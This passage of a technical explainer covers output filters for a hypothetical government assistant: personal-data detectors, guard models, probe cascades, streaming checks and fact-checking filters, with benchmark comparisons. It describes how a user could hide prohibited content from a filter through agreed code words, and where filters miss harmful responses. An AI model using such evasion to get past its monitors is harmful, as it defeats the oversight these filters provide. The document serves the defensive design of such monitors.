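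Recall also fell when the clue was far from the item. In one example, the user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number only much later. Recall was also low for unusual formats, at 0.674 when words replaced digits and 0.631 when extra spaces broke up the item. When the text spelled out letters with the phonetic alphabet, precision was only 0.273, because "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names.

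With the clue in front, recall was 0.956 for English but lower in 11 other languages, ranging from 0.715 for Turkish to 0.821 for Korean. However, the model card elsewhere gives an English recall of 0.863 for what seem to be the same 1,181 examples, so the gap between English and Turkish is either 24 or 15 percentage points. The language results do not include Polish.

Wrongly masked dates are a particular worry for a government assistant, because its answers contain many deadlines. In the example in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks a product's launch date and a project file number, neither of which obviously identifies a private person. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.587 on 100 template-based examples, with dates causing 44.5% of the false alarms. The hypothetical operator would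 do better to ignore the filter's date category and use a pattern for dates of birth.

### Independent tests and rival detectors

Other researchers have compared the Privacy Filter with Presidio, the open-source tool behind PLLuM's masking, and with GLiNER, a family of span detectors that look for categories users describe in words. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) used 32 datasets. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) ranked 35 models on 200 documents, most based on real sources. In *Introducing Rampart*, Groot and Coristine (2026) compared six detectors, including their own, which combines patterns with a small model and masks users' messages in the browser.

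| Test | Measure | Privacy Filter | Presidio | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppala, English customer support | F1, exact spans | 0.596 | 0.430 | Privacy Filter, 0.596 |
| Uppala, medical questions from SPY | F1, exact spans | 0.464 | 0.273 | GPT-4o, 0.702 |
| Vats and colleagues | F1, partial overlap | 0.512 | 0.195 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.636 |
| Brynjólfsson and colleagues | Their own score, from individual characters | 0.578 | Not ranked | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.714 |
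| Groot and Coristine | Recall | 97.4% | 65% | Rampart, 98.4% |

The measures differ, so scores can't be compared across rows. The Privacy Filter beats Presidio in every row that includes both. Large language models do best in three of the five rows, but they take longer and cost more to run on every response. Smaller ones may not be worth using. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) found that open models small enough for a single 96-gigabyte graphics processor were less accurate than a purpose-built tagger and 30 to 1,100 times slower. Graehl's tagger reached an F1 of 88.2% on human-labelled text in seven languages, compared with 69.1% for GLiNER2 and 61.4% for Presidio.

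Rampart's first place deserves some caution. Groot and Coristine trained it on one part of a dataset and tested it on another, which favours it over the others. They also report recall without precision, so a detector that masked every word would score 100%.

Presidio's recall varies widely with the text it is tested on. It caught every personal item in the résumés used by Yashwant and colleagues and 65% in the Rampart test. In the test by Vats and colleagues, it found 23% of the items that appeared in full and 2% of partial ones, such as the last four digits of a number. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector will have the same recall on their own text as it had in someone else's test.

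The Privacy Filter often gets exact boundaries wrong here too. In the test by Vats and colleagues, its F1 fell from 0.512 to 0.171 when only exact spans counted. Uppala found that it detected data in regular formats far better than names. In English customer-support text, its F1 was 0.975 for email addresses, 0.394 for names and 0.304 for addresses. On most of the personal-data datasets for which Uppala gives precision, 46% to 69% of its detections were wrong.

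Uppala's results across languages look much worse than OpenAI's. On names in MultiCoNER, a general name-recognition dataset, Uppala measured F1 scores of 0.397 in English, 0.038 in Farsi and 0.027 in Ukrainian. De Bourcy and colleagues report 0.878 for Arabic and 0.895 for Russian, on synthetic personal data. Many of the names in MultiCoNER probably belong to public figures, whose names the Privacy Filter should not mask. That would lower the English score too, so it can't explain why the Ukrainian score is so much lower.

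Hsu and Berlin trained a detector with only 141 million parameters. One part identifies which categories of sensitive data the text contains, and another marks the spans. The detector keeps a span only if the first part found its category, which removes many strings that only look like sensitive data. They used 100,000 real chatbot conversations to set thresholds for their detector and the models they compared it with, so that false alarms on ordinary text would be rare. On two public benchmarks with their original labels, the detector had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons with larger models, including the Privacy Filter.

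Even a perfect detector would need a policy on what to mask. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people what to mask in their documents. The participants agreed with the researchers on 89.4% of the items that had to be masked and 94.1% of the text that had to stay, but on only 47.7% of the items whose sensitivity depended on context.

### Tests on model responses

Most of these benchmarks use documents, forms or users' messages. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested filters on text written by models in *Safer Reasoning Traces*. They put invented personal data of 11 types into prompts for six language models, asked the models about it, and checked which filters detected the data when it reappeared in a response or in the reasoning before it.

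| Filter | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.414 | 0.632 |
| Simple classifier based on word frequencies | 0.321 | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2 | 0.560 | 0.841 |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.492 | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 0.848 | 0.741 |

The risk-weighted score counts a card number or social security number nine times as much as a name or job title, and three times as much as a phone number. Claude Opus found the most items overall, but GLiNER2 did better on the ones that could do the most damage. The pattern rules didn't cover four of the 11 types, including names, which helps explain their low recall.

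Results also depended on which model had written the response. Claude Opus had a risk-weighted F1 of 0.998 on responses from Llama 3.3 but only 0.256 on those from DeepSeek-R1. The pattern rules did best on DeepSeek-R1's responses, with 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning rewords the data in ways that are hard to detect. Their study came out a month before the Privacy Filter, so it doesn't show how well the filter works on responses.

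### Combining the methods in the hypothetical assistant

The assistant's filter could use patterns to find identity numbers, card numbers and access keys, and a trained detector to find names and addresses. Where two detections overlap, it can keep the longer one, as Yashwant and colleagues do. It then lets detected text through if it appears in the directory of public offices, the list of sample numbers or the user's own message.

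The filter masks what remains with numbered placeholders such as PERSON_1 and PERSON_2. Yashwant and colleagues number their placeholders so that a language model can tell two people apart after masking. The numbers also help a resident tell a case officer from a supervisor when reading the masked text.

The trained detector is fast enough to include. The fastest combination in the résumé test took a median of 13.48 milliseconds per text. At that rate, processing a million responses of similar length each month would take less than four hours of processor time.

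Some public addresses, such as a village mayor's home office, may be missing from the directory, but the operator could train the detector to recognise them from context. De Bourcy and colleagues mention that OpenAI has fine-tuned an internal version of the Privacy Filter to separate private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence.

If the assistant answers in Polish, the operator will have to label Polish examples in any case. Uppala's results suggest that it may not need many. XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, outperformed the unmodified Privacy Filter after training on 100 customer-support examples each in French, German and Spanish. On medical questions it needed about 1,000 examples to do so, and its F1 reached only 0.477 even with all the training data.

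## Detecting prohibited content with guard models

Patterns and span detectors can't distinguish directions for forging a document from advice on how to report a forgery, because the directions have no fixed format and most of their words also appear in the advice. A guard model has a better chance because it classifies the whole text against a written policy.

### How developers build a guard model

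The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how researchers at Alibaba built Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that anyone can download. They began with a policy that lists eight categories of harmful response, including violence, self-harm and copyright violation. The policy has three levels of severity: safe, unsafe and controversial, the last for content that some operators would allow and others would not.

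The team then collected more than 1.19 million labelled examples from people and language models. About 59% were responses and the rest were users' prompts. Models with safety training rarely write harmful responses, so the team generated those with base models, which have not had that training. It also wrote prompts in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", because a guard model might otherwise learn to treat "how to make" as a warning sign.

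Labelling a million examples by hand is expensive, so several Qwen models labelled most of the unlabelled data by vote. Their severity labels had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels, which is good but still leaves some wrong labels in the training data. To find controversial examples, the team trained a strict model and a lenient one by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, then labelled any text on which the two disagreed as controversial.

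Qwen3Guard is an ordinary Qwen3 model trained to state, in a fixed format, the content's severity, its category, and whether the response is a refusal. Other guard models are classifiers that return a number directly. When a model writes its verdict as text, an operator can usually use the probability of the word "Unsafe" as a score and set a threshold on it. Qwen3Guard also offers a simpler choice between a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe.

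Switching a guard model's mode can affect its score more than switching to a different model. On Aegis, a public set of prompts with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On a more permissive set from OpenAI, it had an F1 of 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. A guard model's score on an outside test therefore depends heavily on how closely its policy matches the one used to label the test.

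### A policy fixed in training or supplied at run time

Qwen3Guard and PLLuM's three classifiers learned their policies from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer it from the labels. If the operator changes the policy, someone has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

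gpt-oss-safeguard works differently. It takes the policy and the text as two separate inputs, reasons in writing about how one applies to the other, and then gives a verdict. The hypothetical assistant's operator could paste in its row on prohibited instructions, including the ruling that advice on reporting a forged document should pass. If the filter later blocked an answer about replacing a damaged identity card, staff could add a sentence to the policy, and the new rule would apply to the next response.

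This flexibility reduces accuracy and speed. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends the model when examples are scarce, the harm is new, or a clear explanation matters more than speed.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), which covers a larger and a smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, describes an internal test that applied several policies to each text and counted a result as correct only if every label matched. The larger model got 46.3% right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the general model from which the larger one was built. This scoring understates accuracy on individual policies, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would match all seven only 48% of the time. On two public tests the smaller model did at least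 as well as the larger one, so an operator probably gains little by paying for the larger.

A guard model's written reasoning helps staff see why a borderline answer failed. But it can include invented content, such as rules that aren't in the operator's policy, so it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict.

Reasoning also makes users wait longer. In the tests in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), guard models running on eight data-centre processors took an average of 0.019 seconds when they answered immediately, about 0.026 seconds with reasoning limited to one sentence, and about 0.051 seconds with unrestricted reasoning. Reasoning helped the models apply custom policies, but longer reasoning brought little further benefit, so the one-sentence limit is attractive.

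For the hypothetical assistant, a fixed policy would be enough for violence, because the operator's rules will be much like other operators' rules. A policy supplied at run time is better suited to forged documents, because the exceptions are specific to a government office and will change as staff find new ones.

### Judging the response together with the question

Suppose the assistant writes, "Copy the signature exactly as it appears on the identity card." On its own, this could be advice on forgery. But if the resident asked how to sign a form to renew their own passport, it is ordinary help, and blocking it would be a false alarm.

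A filter that checks only the response can also miss its meaning. A user might tell the assistant to call an application form "the recipe", a photograph "a spoon of sugar" and the passport office "the kitchen". The assistant then writes, "Bring the recipe and two spoons of sugar to the kitchen by Friday." The filter would treat this as a remark about baking. This message is harmless, but the same substitution could hide prohibited content.

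Anthropic originally used one classifier for prompts to its Claude models and another for their responses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt, then checks the response in the context of that prompt as Claude writes it. The share of real traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038%, while the filter used 50% more compute. The drop can't be attributed to context alone, because the new classifier was also larger than the old response classifier and guarded a different version of Claude.

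### A cheap probe before a stronger classifier

Running a larger classifier on every response takes a lot of compute. Operators can reduce the compute needed with a cascade, in which a lightweight first stage checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a stronger second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to object detection in 2001, where a lightweight first layer quickly rejected most of the irrelevant regions in images.

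A flag from the first stage only sends the response to the second stage, so many false alarms are acceptable. The first stage must miss few prohibited responses, however, because the second stage never checks the ones that the first lets through. If each stage independently caught 95% of prohibited responses, the two together would catch only about 90%.

The first stage in Constitutional Classifiers++ is a probe of Claude's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces while processing a token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

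*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *a*s are activations, the *w*s are their weights and *b* is the constant. The total, *z*, is called a logit, and a logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%.

The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

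A single odd token can produce a very high score, so the developers trained the probe on the average logit over 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8. The odd token alone would give a probability of 99.97%, but the average logit of −1.375 gives about 20%. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, since that requires storing only one number.

The training labels caused another difficulty because they apply to whole exchanges. Two answers might both begin "To replace a lost identity card, you will need", after which one lists the official requirements and the other explains how to make a fake. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, even though it is harmless. The developers therefore gave most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with little penalty,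 but it is penalized heavily for a high score on any token in an acceptable answer.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe's logit is 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier's is −3 (5%), the final logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. With a threshold of 50%, the response would go through. Combining the two helps because their mistakes tend to overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

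### Refusals on real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which the filter records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, the hypothetical assistant's million responses would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second stage would clear about 99% of the cases it received.

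Cunningham and colleagues' new system refuses about a third less often than the previous one, which refused 0.073% of real traffic when they rebuilt and ran it. The usual comparison gives an 87% drop because it uses the 0.38% that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for the previous system. That 0.38% was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' earlier two-stage version, which used a small classifier instead of a probe, had an even lower rate of 0.036%, so the probe's main advantage is that it takes less compute.

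A refusal rate also isn't quite the same as a false positive rate, because some of the requests may have been rightly refused. A low refusal rate doesn't show that the system catches everything it should, and no filter tested so far has been perfect.

### The average cost per response

The cost of a two-stage filter is easy to work out:

average cost = cost of the first stage + share escalated × cost of the second stage

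The table takes one call to the stronger classifier as the unit of cost, and assumes that escalated exchanges are of ordinary length.

| Design | First stage | Share escalated | Average cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifier on everything | None | Not applicable | 1 |
| Small classifier first | 0.33 | 10% | 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 |
| Probe first | About 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

The probe design uses about an eighth as much compute as the one with a small classifier, which agrees with the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report a fortyfold reduction compared with their first exchange classifier. Part of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, which cut the stronger classifier's compute to a third before any savings from the cascade.

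Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of roughly 1% extra computing, down from 23.7% for the previous system. The 1% is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same filter would add a higher percentage to a smaller model, which needs less computing to produce each response.

OpenAI also uses two stages. Small, fast classifiers pick out text about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and an internal reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then applies the detailed policy. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

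A probe needs access to the model's activations. An operator has this access if it runs an open model on its own servers, but not if it buys responses through a company's API. PLLuM's Guard receives only text, so its developers would have to connect it to the model's activations or use a small guard model as the first stage.

### Checking text while the model is still writing

PLLuM's filter checks streamed text one sentence at a time, but a filter can also check fixed chunks of text or every token. Suppose a model writes a 320-token answer at 50 tokens a second. The waits below exclude the time each check takes.

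| What the filter waits for | Wait before the first words appear |
|---|---|
| The whole response | 6.4 seconds |
| A buffer of 40 tokens | 0.8 seconds |
| A chunk of 32 tokens | 0.64 seconds |
| Two tokens | 0.04 seconds |

A filter that holds back a fixed buffer delays the first words of a response, but adds no further delay as long as it checks text as fast as the model generates it.

Small chunks take a lot of computation with an ordinary guard model, because it has to reprocess all the text so far at every check. Checking a 320-token answer every 32 tokens means processing 32 tokens, then 64, and so on up to 320. The total is 1,760 tokens, or 5.5 times the length of the answer. For an answer twice as long, the factor is 10.5. Storing intermediate results between checks avoids much of the repetition.

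The streaming version of Qwen3Guard processes each token once, as it arrives, and immediately estimates the probabilities of safe, unsafe and controversial content. To train it, the Qwen Team needed to know where each harmful response became harmful. The researchers cut responses off after each token and had several models write different endings. They marked a token as the start of the harmful content if at least 85% of the endings were unsafe or controversial and a separate model classified the text up to that point as already unsafe. The second condition matters because a harmless opening can often lead to a harmful ending.

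*NExT-Guard* (2026) presents a streaming filter that needs no such labels for individual tokens. In its tests, a response counts as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point. This rule is sensible because one trigger would stop the answer in practice, but it gives long answers more chances to set off a false alarm. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a 320-token answer would have about a 0.32% chance of at least one.

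Qwen3Guard reduces this risk by flagging a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. Its streaming version scored about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete responses. Some loss is unavoidable, because a sentence such as "The caller will ask you to read out your PIN" may turn out to be the start of a warning about fraud.

In about 86% of 813 test responses, the filter's first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had chosen. The filter did less well when the text also included a model's reasoning, and caught the problem within 128 tokens in about two thirds of 569 cases. At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens take about two and a half seconds to appear.

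### When half the answer is already visible

If a violation appears partway through an answer, a filter can stop the stream and show a refusal, as PLLuM's does. The app can also clear the text already on the screen, but the user may have read or copied it by then.

A filter can also hold back a little text so that the model can rewrite a harmful passage before the user sees it. The Qwen Team tested this with CARE, a system that keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer. When the guard model flags something, CARE goes back, prompts the model to reconsider, and lets it write the passage again, up to five times. The user never sees the problem if it started within the buffer, but if the guard model detects it later, some of the harmful text is already visible.

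With CARE, the share of responses classified as safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% under one judging model and from 64.7% to 95.7% under another. The rewrites added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. However, about nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful, so ordinary users would rarely wait that long.

OpenAI sometimes runs its slower check in the background while the user reads, and intervenes if the check finds prohibited content. This removes the delay, but some prohibited text will be visible for a while. The method suits content that does little damage in a few seconds. It would be a poor choice for passwords or private addresses, because seeing them once is enough to cause harm.

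The hypothetical assistant could reasonably skip streaming for short answers. Four sentences are perhaps 100 tokens, which take two seconds to generate, and waiting for the full answer lets the filter mask, delete or rewrite any part of it. For longer answers, the operator could release one sentence at a time.

### The BELLS-O comparison

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 safety filters, 23 of them on model responses. The tests on responses used 1,300 pairs of questions and responses, with 100 harmful pairs in each of ten categories and 300 acceptable pairs on everyday subjects. Some filters were dedicated guard models, and others were general language models given a short prompt to judge the text.

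| Filter | Type | Detection | False alarms | Delay in seconds | Price per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Guard | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.11 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.24 |
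| Lakera Guard | Guard | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | Guard | 92.8% | 0.7% | 0.05 | $0.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Guard | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.52 | $0.10 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 | $0.10 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Guard | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 | Free |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 | $0.03 |

Here, "detection" means recall and "false alarms" means the false positive rate. The differences in detection among the top five are not statistically significant, so Ministral's first place is little evidence that it detects more than the others. But its 6.9% false alarm rate matters, because it would wrongly flag about 68,000 of the hypothetical assistant's 990,000 acceptable responses each month.

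Qwen3Guard 8B has the best combination of results. It detects about as much as GPT-5.2 in roughly a ninth of the time, although its time excludes network delay and GPT-5.2's includes it. It needs strict mode to do this, since loose mode detects only 88.8%. The prices are for checking one response at a time. Processing many together would cut Qwen3Guard's price from about $0.09 to $0.01 per 1,000 responses.

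Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on 300 acceptable pairs, but the 95% interval that Waibl and colleagues give for its false alarm rate reaches 1.3%. At that rate, the assistant would have about 12,900 false alarms a month. The rate must be below about 1% for most of the assistant's flags to be correct, and this test is too small to show whether it is.

The test pairs were also easier than real traffic is likely to be. A language model wrote all the responses, and the questions left out borderline cases. Qwen3Guard's detection and false alarm rates on these pairs imply an F1 of about 98%, but its F1 averaged 83.9% on seven other English test sets of responses. Some of that gap comes from differences in policy.

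The synthetic text may also have favoured one of the filters. In the first trial, on prompts, a small Mistral model detected about 97%, far more than the others. Another Mistral model had written some of those prompts, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that the filter was picking up the style of a related model. After a different model paraphrased the text, the filter's score fell to 94%, while the others' scores barely changed. The researchers then paraphrased the responses too. One researcher checked 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs by hand, and the team confirmed all 300 acceptable ones.

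Detection also varied by category, which an average doesn't show. Across all 23 filters, it was lowest for the category covering plagiarism, spam and fraudulent credentials, at 71.5%, and next lowest for scams and manipulation, at 77.9%. Both categories are close to what the hypothetical assistant most needs to catch. Qwen3Guard 8B detected 84% in the first and 90% in the second, but each category had only 100 examples, so the true rates could be several points higher or lower.

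### Two stages for the hypothetical assistant

If the operator had no access to the model's activations, it could use Qwen3Guard 0.6B as the first stage and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with the operator's own written policy, as the second. At the prices in the table, the first stage would cost about $40 for a million responses. If it escalated 5.5% of them, the second stage would add about $5.50. Running gpt-oss-safeguard on every response would cost about $100, so the saving of about $55 is too small to matter to a government office.

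The gain in speed is more useful than the savings. Most residents would wait 0.05 seconds for the check instead of 0.52, and only those whose responses are escalated would wait 0.57. The savings would matter more with GPT-5.2 as the second stage, because the cost would be about $92 a month instead of $950.

In strict mode, the small Qwen3Guard would miss 7.2% of harmful responses like those in BELLS-O, and no second stage could recover them. Qwen3Guard would also escalate well under 5.5% of the assistant's traffic, so the operator could lower its threshold until it escalated about 5.5%. This should catch some of the missed responses, and the second stage could deal with the extra false alarms.

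## Detecting false or unsupported statements

A guard model will normally pass a response that gives a wrong closing time, because the error breaks no content policy. Factual errors are common enough to need a separate check. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the test questions it failed to answer correctly. The figure for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%, with both models running at maximum reasoning effort.

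### What the guessing rate counts

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gets these figures from a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. The model receives a difficult question on a subject such as law, health or software, without documents or a search tool. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

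Another model then grades the answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader counts "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as wrong and "I'm not certain" as not answered. The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is:

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not answered)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which readers can use to work out how many wrong answers a model gave.

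| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The rows for Argon, Carbon and Opus 5.5 are based on Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the row for Fable 5.2 is based on the leaderboard in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The "Wrong" column, the last column, the guessing rate for Fable 5.2 and the share correct for Opus 5.5 were calculated from rounded figures, so they could be off by a few points. The last column ignores partly correct answers.

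Fable 5.2 seems to guess at least as readily as Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge. The last column matters most for a filter, which only handles answers the model gives. On these questions, a filter would need to remove about one in five of Opus 5.5's answers, compared with one in 25 of Argon's.

A low guessing rate also doesn't mean a model is knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate can also change with the effort setting. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so an operator should test the setting it plans to use.

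Newer models don't always guess less. On an earlier version of the test, the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the current version, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The hypothetical assistant should make fewer errors than these figures suggest, because it can look up official documents and few residents ask about subjects like coal coke. The current version of the benchmark has 3,000 questions and also leaves out those that had become too easy for leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The guessing rates are therefore better evidence that models still guess than of how often this assistant would be wrong.

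### From a response to separate claims

A response can be partly true, so a filter usually checks it one claim at a time:

1. Split the response into claims. "The form is free and you can send it by post" contains two.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone.
3. Find evidence, such as passages from official web pages.
4. Score how well the evidence supports the claim.
5. Compare the score with a threshold and decide whether to keep the claim.

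*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets two conditions for rewriting a claim so that it stands alone. A reader must be able to understand it without the rest of the response, and it must mean the same as it did in context. In the paper's method, a model lists the questions a reader would ask on seeing the claim alone, then adds any answers that the context clearly gives. For example, "It expires after ten years" might become "An adult's passport expires after ten years."

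An extracted claim can be clear on its own but misrepresent the original sentence. Suppose the assistant writes, "The newspaper wrongly reported that the clerk had taken bribes." When splitting the response into claims, the filter might extract "The clerk had taken bribes", which reverses the meaning. It would then find the claim false and delete a true sentence.

The splitter can also miss a claim, which the filter then never checks. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* therefore includes a check called element coverage, which compares the extracted claims with a list of the elements in the original text.

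### Checking a four-sentence biography

Suppose a resident asks who Ewa Lis is, and the assistant writes: "Ewa Lis studied economics in Toruń. She joined the passport office in 2012. She speaks Ukrainian. She is the office's deputy director."

Lis is an invented official. The filter's source is her staff page, which gives the same degree and job title but says she joined in 2015 and doesn't mention languages. Nobody has updated the page since March, and Lis became director in September.

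Each sentence contains one claim, so the text is easy to split into claims. The filter replaces "She" with "Ewa Lis" and "the office" with "the passport office" so that each claim makes sense on its own. The claim about her job also needs a date, because it was true in March but is false in December. A model then compares each claim with the staff page and gives three possible verdicts scores that add up to 1. The scores here are invented.

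| Claim | Supported | Contradicted | Neither | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewa Lis studied economics in Toruń | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | True |
| Ewa Lis joined the passport office in 2012 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | False |
| Ewa Lis speaks Ukrainian | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | True |
| Ewa Lis is the passport office's deputy director in December 2026 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Outdated |

If the filter deletes every claim with a support score below 0.5, it correctly removes the wrong year and keeps the degree. But it also removes the true claim about Ukrainian and keeps the outdated job title, even though the model read the staff page correctly.

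The outdated claim scores 0.95 and the true claim about Ukrainian scores 0.02, so any threshold that removes the outdated claim also removes the true one, even if the threshold is chosen with a statistical guarantee. The filter needs better evidence. If it also retrieved the September announcement of Lis's promotion, it could detect that the two sources disagree and prefer the newer one. It should also lower the score of a claim about someone's current job when the only source is nine months old.

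### Unsupported is not the same as false

A statement is unsupported if a particular source does not back it up, but it may still be true. Operators who treat unsupported statements as false can delete many true ones.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 claims against a source, and 950 of them are true. The source supports 800 of the true claims and doesn't mention the other 150. It contradicts 30 of the 50 false claims and doesn't mention the other 20. Suppose also that the filter correctly labels every claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

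| Rule | Claims deleted | False claims deleted | True claims deleted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every claim the source doesn't support | 200 | 50 | 150 | 100% | 25% |
| Delete only claims the source contradicts | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60% | 100% |

The detector is perfect in both rows, yet three quarters of the deletions under the stricter rule are mistakes. Neither rule works very well for ordinary information. It would be better to look for more evidence on the 170 claims that the source doesn't mention, and to decide in the policy what happens if none is found.

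The hypothetical assistant's policy already applies the stricter rule to accusations and the looser one to deadlines and fees. A resident may lose an appeal if the assistant leaves out a true deadline, but loses little if it omits an accusation that is true.

The filter's log should also distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. For the claim about Ukrainian, it should record "not on the staff page" instead of "false". Otherwise, someone who later uses the log to correct the model may teach it that Lis doesn't speak Ukrainian.

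### Entailment against a given source

The scores in the biography are typical of an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. It can be small and fast because it only compares two passages and doesn't have to store facts about passports or officials. It needs a source to check against, so it suits an assistant that already retrieves documents before it answers.

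A filter that checks every claim in a response against every retrieved passage makes 80 comparisons for four claims and 20 passages. Most filters would do better to check each claim against only the three most relevant passages, which reduces the number to 12.

A filter that checks a claim against one passage at a time may wrongly delete it when the evidence is spread across several. For example, one passage might say that children's applications follow the same rules as adults', and another that adults need one photograph. Together they support "A child's application needs one photograph", but neither does so alone, so the filter would delete the claim unless it gave the model both passages at once.

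An entailment model can't detect an error in the source itself. Even a very accurate one would pass outdated instructions like those the mObywatel team found.

### Search and a judging model

A filter can also search for evidence after the model has written its response, then use a larger language model to assess that evidence. This could settle three of the hard cases in Lis's biography if the search finds the September announcement, the year she joined and an interview in which she speaks Ukrainian.

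The operator needs a search index and a capable judging model, and checking can be slow because each claim may take a search and a model call. Searching the open web also sends the topics residents ask about, and sometimes people's names, to another company. An index of official pages avoids this but will contain less.

Search is poor at catching errors that many pages repeat, because the judge may count five copies of one mistake as five independent sources. Search can also return pages about a different person named Ewa Lis. The judge has to check each person's role in the events, or it could repeat Copilot's mistake about Martin Bernklau.

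The judge needs testing like any other detector. Jackson and colleagues compared several candidates with human graders and chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the human graders. Its task was easier than that of a filter's judge because it was given the right answer, while a filter's judge has only the search results to check against.

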